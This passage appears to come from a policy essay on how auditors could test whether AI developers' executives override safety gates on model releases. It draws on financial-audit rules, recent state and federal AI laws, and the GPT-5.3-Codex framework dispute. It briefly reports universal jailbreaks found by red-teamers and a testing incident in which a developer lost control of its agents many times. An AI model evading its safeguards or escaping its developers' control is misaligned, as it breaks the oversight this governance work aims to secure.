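Toner did better than random selection would have, perhaps because Altman had called the features controversial, which was a good reason to choose them. An auditor could also check all 100 statements. This might take a day or two if a register lists each approval separately, but it could take weeks if approvals are scattered across emails and chat messages.

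A fairer test of the procedures would start from releases that nobody has complained about. An auditor could draw 30 past releases at random from several developers and check whether each had a genuine approval, dated before the launch, for the model that was released. If all 30 did, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of these developers' releases lacked one. This check would still miss cases like Murati's, in which the model went through review and the records looked normal. To have any chance of finding those, the auditor would have to interview people about some of the 30 releases.

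## Evidence from published frameworks and laws on what an auditor could test

An auditor who wanted to draw 30 past releases and check their approvals would need written rules on what each release required, records of what happened, and access to those records. Developers have published some of the rules, and a few laws now make them binding. So far, access has depended mostly on the developer's consent.

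### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

Many of the criteria concern how a company identifies and measures risks, so the total score is weak evidence about override. The governance scores are more relevant, and their median was 20%. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, the function that checks a company's own controls and reports to its board. It was also unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

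That last gap matters most for the adapted tests, because an auditor can't check that the right person approved a release if nobody has written down who that is. METR found accountability arrangements in every framework it compared, but the low governance scores suggest that many of them are not detailed enough to test against.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A developer could have a good internal audit team that it never mentions, or promise to hire one and not do it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

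More encouragingly, a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% on governance, 55 points above the median. This gap was the widest of the four areas scored. In risk analysis, the gap was only 11 points because no developer did well. Most of the missing governance rules therefore already exist in some competitor's framework, and a developer could copy them without waiting for new research.

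### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes release decisions and the board can reverse them. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds several records that an auditor could ask for. For example, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it undertakes to include in its written justification any foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. An auditor could check six months later whether any of those conditions had arisen, which would effectively be a retrospective review.

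OpenAI also promises to publish a justification within 30 days for each material change to the newer framework, and to assess the framework at least once a year. Its listed security measures include detailed logs and approval by more than one person for access to unreleased model weights. An auditor could compare those logs with the release approvals.

However, the rules on who decides are still in an appendix to the older document, while OpenAI names the newer one as its framework under Californian law. If a chief executive broke a rule that appeared only in the appendix, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company had not broken the framework the law covers. The newer document also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for European purposes, but does not state whether they could stop a release.

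Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the release decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board, along with the capability report and any staff feedback. The policy also committed the company to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures. Such a review is close to a voluntary release audit, though it need not include a search for management override. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an auditor would have to apply the version in force on the day of each release.

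Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was the least specific of the three about who gives approval. It left approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and gave several internal councils as examples. An auditor would have to find out which council approved a given model and whether Google chose that council before or after the result was known.

Neither the Anthropic text nor the Google text seems to give anyone an express power to reverse a release. Directors can usually overrule executives without one, but an express power would give the auditor something to test, such as whether the directors received the documents in time to use it.

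### Putting override within internal audit

Gomez and colleagues place override controls within the scope of internal audit. They find little evidence that outside assurance currently covers company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but neither shows whether an executive bypassed a release gate.

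Gomez and colleagues sort the information an internal auditor might need into four kinds:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls
- operational, such as interviews, incident records and internal test results
- technical, such as logs, evaluations and code.

An auditor testing for override needs the organisation chart to see who may approve a release, the internal report to see what that person read, interviews to ask about any oral instructions, and the serving logs to see which model ran. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheap and unlikely to delay a launch. They rate audits that cover governance, systems and models together as expensive, with a moderate risk of delay. An override audit would probably belong in this second group.

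Timing is another difficulty. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three major releases, some already replaced. They also discuss quarterly and continuous reviews, and suggest unscheduled reviews after a release without sign-offs. These unscheduled reviews would add little work if such releases are rare, as they should be.

Internal auditors know the company well and can see material that it would hesitate to show outsiders. But they are its employees, and the person they most need to check may be the chief executive. Reporting to the board helps only if the board also controls the auditors' pay and dismissal. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. They see advantages in combining an internal audit chief with outside specialists. When testing for management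 override, the outside specialists should probably examine the chief executive's own decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, including governance records, interviews with staff, and the allocation of computing power. They grade the confidence that an audit can provide:

- **Level 1** is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
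- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** require the auditor to take progressively less on trust. Neither is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot audits to change this.

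Override usually involves deception, which an auditor can rule out only at level 4, so it might seem that nobody can audit for override yet.

That conclusion goes too far, because financial auditors cannot rule out deception either. An auditor at level 2 could still find and report a model released without approval, but could not promise a board that no override had occurred. The auditor should state this limit in the opinion, perhaps by listing which records came only from the company.

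Level 1 is probably too low for these tests. An auditor who sees only the files a developer has chosen can check whether those files agree with each other, but can't perform a completeness test.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit finding to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. If an auditor concluded in March that only two engineers could switch off a release gate, and the company gave that power to 30 more in May, the March conclusion would lapse. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, and the PCAOB's inspection findings suggest that such oversight is worth having.

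### The law behind a financial audit

The Securities Exchange Act gives auditors of listed American companies legal backing beyond the company's goodwill. It requires these companies to keep accurate books and prohibits anyone from knowingly circumventing their internal accounting controls. An executive can therefore break the law by overriding a control, even if the published accounts are correct.

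Three other provisions deal with the people who talk to the auditor and with what the auditor must do next.

- **Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act** makes the chief executive and the finance chief certify each annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, involving managers or others with a significant role in the controls.
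- **Section 303** forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to mislead, coerce or manipulate the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading.
- **Section 10A of the Exchange Act** tells the auditor what to do about a suspected illegal act. The auditor informs management and makes sure the audit committee knows. If the act is material and the company does not put it right, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must go to the SEC directly, whether or not the auditor also resigns.

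Financial auditors get access to records mainly because they have leverage. A listed company has to file audited accounts, and an auditor who has not seen enough evidence cannot give a clean opinion. An AI developer does not need an auditor's signature on any equivalent document before releasing a model.

The table compares this with the main rules and proposals for AI developers.

| | Must an auditor test release decisions? | May the auditor see internal records? | Is the auditor protected from false statements? |
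|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | No outside audit; the company assigns responsibility for assurance | The company decides | Not specifically |
| California's SB 53 | No audit | No | No auditor to protect, but the company may not misstate its compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit | No | No auditor to protect, but the state can fine the company for false statements |
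| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, indirectly, from 2028 | Yes, "materials" | Partly; the company is liable, not the executive |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, indirectly | Yes, including staff and systems | Partly; the bill mainly covers certain written reports |
| White House accord | The auditor assesses controls | Not in the reported terms | No penalties |

None of the six requires an auditor to look for management override.

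### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under Commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a signatory must define and document who is responsible for assessing its risk management, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The signatory may use internal auditors, outsiders or both.

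This gives an auditor a useful starting document, because the company has to name the people responsible, but it doesn't give an outsider any right to enter the company. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and fine a developer for incorrect or misleading answers, so European law protects the regulator better than it protects an auditor.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The law firm Cooley writes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that these laws generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks.

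An auditor hired voluntarily would still benefit from these frameworks and laws. A published framework gives the auditor a rule to test against, and the state's power to fine a company for a false account of its compliance gives executives who know about it some reason to be careful. But if the company never hires an auditor, nobody outside it compares that account with the logs unless a regulator investigates.

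### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

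The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must comply with the framework, and the auditor must report and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have enough power.

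Release decisions are therefore within the audit, but no clause requires the auditor to pick particular releases, test for completeness or interview anyone. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American finance, generally accepted auditing standards include the override procedures, so an auditor could argue that some version of them belongs in these audits, but a developer could answer that those standards concern financial statements. Until someone writes standards for AI audits, an auditor who wants to run the override tests should specify them in the contract.

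The right of access covers "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. Approvals, evaluation runs and serving logs seem to qualify. The developer may ban copying or note-taking for security reasons. Matching 1,240 changes against their tickets would then be slow unless the auditor could run the comparison on the developer's computers. The word "materials" may not cover interviews.

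The protection for employees who speak up has a related gap. A company may not punish covered employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but the protection does not extend to reports made to the outside auditor. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include the Pellworth engineer who entered last year's form number. Other whistleblower laws may protect such people, but an engineer deciding whether to answer an auditor's question is unlikely to know that.

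The company must provide an internal channel for anonymous staff reports and share those reports with directors and officers every quarter. It need not share a report with a director or officer whom the report accuses. This exception is useful in testing for management override, and an auditor should ask for any reports that the company withheld from its chief executive.

Two definitions could let a company keep a release outside the rules. A model does not count as deployed if the company gives it to outsiders mainly for research, development or evaluation, so Pellworth might claim that its "technical trial" with 40,000 employees was an evaluation. The developer also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, which gives it some room to label a substantial change a "minor update". The auditor would have to test these labels in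 the same way as they would test the stated reason for an unusual transaction.

Lying to the auditor would often be illegal, though the law does not mention it specifically. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement, publicly or privately, about its compliance with its framework. Suppose Pellworth is large enough to be covered and its framework requires it to report every test run. The head of testing tells the auditor that staff ran the hacking tests once, when he knows they ran them five times. Illinois could fine Pellworth up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. The law sets no penalty for the head of testing, whereas Section 303 would make an executive personally liable for misleading a financial auditor in order to falsify the accounts.

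To protect the auditor's independence, Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, and Illinois does not reserve that choice for independent directors, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley does. The auditor also has no duty like the one in Section 10A to take a serious finding to the board and then to the government. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

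### The FRONTIER Act

Six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the same day. Congress has not passed it. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of compliance with their frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

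Both would get better access than an Illinois auditor. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives them timely access to necessary "records, personnel, systems", so a developer could not easily refuse an interview with an evaluator. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day. The licensed organisation would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the government would learn of a refusal even if nobody took the developer to court.

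The reporting line is also better, because the licensed organisation would send each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so no executive could soften it first. The organisation could refer violations to the Attorney General. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's use. This duty to alert is the closest equivalent to Section 10A in any of the AI texts, but it depends on the model's danger, so an executive who faked an approval for a fairly harmless model would not trigger it.

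The bill is narrower than the Illinois law on false statements. It forbids knowingly false statements in the public report on each new model, and penalises misrepresentations in the report a developer files after an assessment. Neither the audit section nor the verification section expressly forbids an executive from lying to the auditor in an interview.

This difference could matter because the bill would also restrict state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks, and this clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, auditors might gain a right to interview staff but lose the broader Illinois ban on false statements about compliance. Adding a sentence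 modelled on Section 303 would solve the problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The signatories said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

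Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The reported terms include no right to see particular records and no penalty for misleading the auditor.

An audit of whether controls work can also miss override. At Pellworth, the auditor might try to deploy a model without a form number, find that the software blocks it, and conclude that the control works. That test would not detect that the engineer typed in an old number on the chief executive's instruction.

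The companies have promised to hire auditors, and someone now has to write the contracts. Without waiting for Congress, or for Illinois in 2028, a board committee could write a contract that requires the override tests, lists the logs and staff the auditor may access, and makes giving the auditor a false answer grounds for dismissal.

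## Where fraud auditing has no counterpart in release decisions

In financial auditing, outsiders write the accounting rules, most errors can be measured in money, fraud involves deception, and a company can usually correct its accounts later. Release decisions lack each of these features to some degree, and a contract can't supply them even if it gives an auditor access to every log and employee.

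### Rules that the company writes itself

Under the PCAOB's definition, fraudulent reporting causes the accounts not to conform to generally accepted accounting principles. A finance director who dislikes the rule on when to record a sale can interpret it loosely but can't change it.

A release decision can be reckless without being false. The closest equivalent to an accounting rule is the developer's own safety framework. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Forlini (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a report on the group's second complaint about OpenAI. The group's first complaint, in February 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken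 a rule that it wrote.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

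The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's April 2025 text. For a model with High cyber capability, the text requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the adjacent column, which explains the risk, describes a model that has this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

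The stricter reading seems more natural, because the column that lists the requirements doesn't include the condition. At least one outsider also read the text this way before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use as a consequence of High cyber capability, though it adds "probably", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

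The choice of reading mattered. On the stricter reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement with a Safeguards Report arguing that the model was safe because it could not act autonomously. An appendix to the framework allows this argument and suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of this and had relied on proxies. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for such a report.

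OpenAI's position has a weakness even on its own reading. It rated the model High for cyber capability because it could not rule that level out. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to autonomy. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

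A company cannot settle an accounting dispute like this by publishing a note about what the rule was meant to say. An auditor of the GPT-5.3-Codex release could have reported both readings and the evidence for each, but would have had no outside authority to cite for choosing between them.

### Statements about the process

But a company also makes factual statements about how it reached its decision, and these can be false. For example, OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process". An auditor can check whether that was true without deciding what the framework means.

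OpenAI promises in the framework to document the reports sent to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The auditor would look for the group's judgement on autonomy and check that it was dated before 5 February. The auditor would also read earlier launch plans. If staff had listed the misalignment safeguards as a requirement in December, and someone deleted that line in January after learning the safeguards would not be ready, the "ambiguity" would look quite different. The auditor would then ask who approved the new reading. Proposed changes to the framework go to the advisory group for a recommendation, and a manager could avoid that step by calling a change a clarification.

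If all these records were in order, the auditor should report no override, even if the Midas Project is right that OpenAI broke its framework, because a company can misread its own rule openly and in good faith.

The September complaint would be easier to check. Forlini reports that OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework commits it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. An auditor could ask for the tiers and when staff assigned them. If staff assigned them before launch, OpenAI failed to publish them; if not, any internal statement that the assessment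 was complete was false.

A rule that changes during a release is harder to audit. The April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards for that level. But Constantin reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework two weeks before its *Path to Astra* disclosed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September 2026. To test compliance, an auditor would need to know which text applied on each day, when OpenAI specified the new safeguards, and whether development continued in the meantime.

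The auditor can give an opinion on whether the company described its process truthfully, but usually not on whether the release was "correct". Developers could narrow the gap by keeping a dated list of interpretations and applying each new one only to models whose tests have not yet begun. OpenAI would then have had to decide what the row in the table meant before seeing GPT-5.3-Codex's scores.

### How large a departure matters

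Financial auditors don't investigate every error. If a company earns £40 million, its auditor may decide that mistakes totalling less than £2 million would not change anyone's view of the accounts. The IAASB asks auditors to consider the circumstances of a fraud as well as its amount, but money gives them a common unit and a place to start.

Nothing similar exists for a skipped safety review. An auditor could try to calculate an expected loss. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a bypass adds one chance in a million of a $200 billion disaster, the expected loss is $200,000. If it adds one chance in 10,000, the expected loss is $20 million. With a limit of $5 million, the auditor would ignore the bypass at the lower probability and report it at the higher one, but could not tell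 from any record of past outcomes which probability was right.

The choice of harm is also arbitrary. According to Nolan, California's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A departure that could contribute to 200 deaths would matter under the law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

One alternative is to treat every bypass as material. One argument for this is that a manager who evades a gate for a harmless model has shown that he can evade it for a dangerous one. It also stops executives from arguing afterwards that a bypass was too small to mention.

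Taken literally, though, the rule would be unworkable. In the earlier example of a large developer, 50 changes in one quarter had no matching ticket, and 45 of them were automatic rollbacks or emergency repairs. At that rate, a board would receive 200 "material" findings a year and would soon stop reading them. The rule would also penalise developers with more gates, because they have more to bypass. The commentary on GPT-5.3-Codex similarly argues that California's law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

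It seems better to judge materiality by the kind of bypass. A deliberate bypass by a senior manager should always be material, regardless of the model's capabilities. Finance has a precedent for this, since American executives must tell their auditors about any fraud by managers, however small. An accidental bypass should be material if it left a compulsory safeguard off or if the missing information could have changed the decision. The auditor can count the remaining bypasses and give the board the total alongside the number of gates.

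If a Pellworth engineer restores last month's approved model at 3 a.m. and opens the ticket later that morning, the auditor adds the bypass to the total. If the chief executive has an engineer reuse an old form number for a model that scores 20 on the hacking tests, the auditor reports it to the board, even though the model is harmless. This rule is workable, but it doesn't measure how much danger a bypass caused. The auditor should tell the board this, because a board used to financial audits may take "material" to mean "dangerous".

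### Risks that an executive accepts openly

Auditors find fraud partly through signs of concealment, such as the altered shipping documents, forged signatures and missing contracts that the PCAOB mentions. An executive who writes "I know the safeguards are weak, and I accept the risk" leaves no such signs, and most frameworks do not forbid this.

For example, OpenAI paid for 1,375 hours of attacks on the software that blocks dangerous cyber requests to GPT-5.3-Codex. The attackers found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six test requests, and 14 partial ones. OpenAI described them as "not blocking", promised to fix them, and released the model. It published these numbers itself in its account of the model, along with a list of the remaining risks.

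Whether or not this was a bad decision, the procedures can still find several things.

The auditor can test the stated reasons. OpenAI judged the risk of undiscovered jailbreaks acceptable mainly because finding them would be "challenging", because its monitoring could still catch people who succeeded, and because it expected to fix publicly known jailbreaks quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of requests that OpenAI had supplied. This weakens the first reason but bears less on the other two, since an ordinary user who tried the same request 200 times might well lose the account. An auditor could ask how often that happens.

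Promises to fix problems are also easy to check. The auditor would ask for the date staff fixed each of the six jailbreaks, then have someone try them again. If a chief executive accepts a "temporary" risk at each of eight launches and resolves only two, six remain open, and the board may never have seen them listed together.

An executive can also be candid about a risk on an internal risk-acceptance form while misleading the public about it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. A court may reject these allegations, but an auditor could look for this kind of discrepancy at any developer by comparing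 the internal risk acceptance with what the company told customers.

These procedures don't cover a decision that is honest and authorised but foolish. Auditors shouldn't try to close that gap by calling such decisions override, because they would then have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and no profession has a standard for that. They can instead give the board a list of every risk that executives accepted, with the reasons and the evidence against them, and leave the judgement to the directors.

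### Testing before or after a launch

A company that finds an error in last year's accounts can publish corrected ones to replace them, though an investor who relied on the false figures may already have sold at a loss. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, because everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy. If the developer instead hosts the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off, but users may have done harm with it by then.

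This is a strong argument for testing before launch. The trouble is that some of the best evidence does not exist yet.

| Test | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Does an approval exist, and does it cover this model? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the board read the report that the reviewers signed? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the approvals match the serving logs? | Only for trials and internal use | Yes |
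| Was the reason for an unusual release honest? | The auditor can check documents, but not what the company did next | Yes, more fully |
| Were the risk estimates biased? | Only by looking at earlier models | Yes, after some months |
| What do staff remember? | Memories are fresh, but people are busy and want to launch | People have more time, but some will have left |

Suppose managers override a gate in ten launches. A three-day check before launch would catch four of the overrides, and a month-long review afterwards would catch eight if it ran alone. If the review catches the same share of the overrides that the check missed, the two together would catch about nine. That is a good reason to do both for hosted models. For published weights, only the check could keep people from getting the model, and it would do so in four of the ten launches. The later review could only discourage future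 overrides.

A staged release would improve the auditor's chances of detecting an override. Pellworth could open a hosted model to 200 people for two weeks before widening access, and the auditor could match the serving logs from that period against the approvals. A developer that plans to publish weights could host the model for a month first. Both options would delay the full release, and a competitor may take advantage of the delay.

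### When the auditor becomes part of the decision

If a model can't launch until the auditor agrees, the auditor has become another release gate. Executives will then pressure the auditor as they pressure everyone else, perhaps the night before a launch. If the release goes badly, the chief executive can say that the auditor approved it. An auditor who approved a release is also poorly placed to investigate later whether that decision was sound.

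Financial auditors already face a milder version of this problem, since they can delay a listed company's accounts by withholding an opinion. But they do not decide what the company should sell or build. A check before launch could work the same way if the auditor stated only facts, such as "the form is complete, and the approval covers this model" or "we could not find the second evaluation run". The board or the chief executive would still decide whether to launch. A different team should do the later review, because the first team would otherwise be checking its own work.

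The line between auditing a company and helping it will be hard to maintain in practice, because an auditor who finds a gap in the form two days before launch will want to help fill it, and the company will be grateful. Outside assessors are also working more closely with developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help. People who work on site will probably learn things that a visitor would miss, but they may also come to share the staff's view of which risks are normal. Evaluating models is also a different job from checking how executives use the results, and one group should be wary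 of doing both for the same launch.

Even a perfect check before release can come too late, because a model can do harm during testing. Developers often remove safeguards for tests, so a test can be more dangerous than the released product. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release decision. According to the Attorney General of California, the attack lasted about two and a half days, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

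An audit that begins with the release decision would miss all of this. Before staff at Pellworth ran a model with its safeguards off, the chief executive or head of testing would need to sign a form stating what would contain the model and who would be watching. The auditor could then test those forms like any other approval and compare them with logs from the computers that ran the tests.
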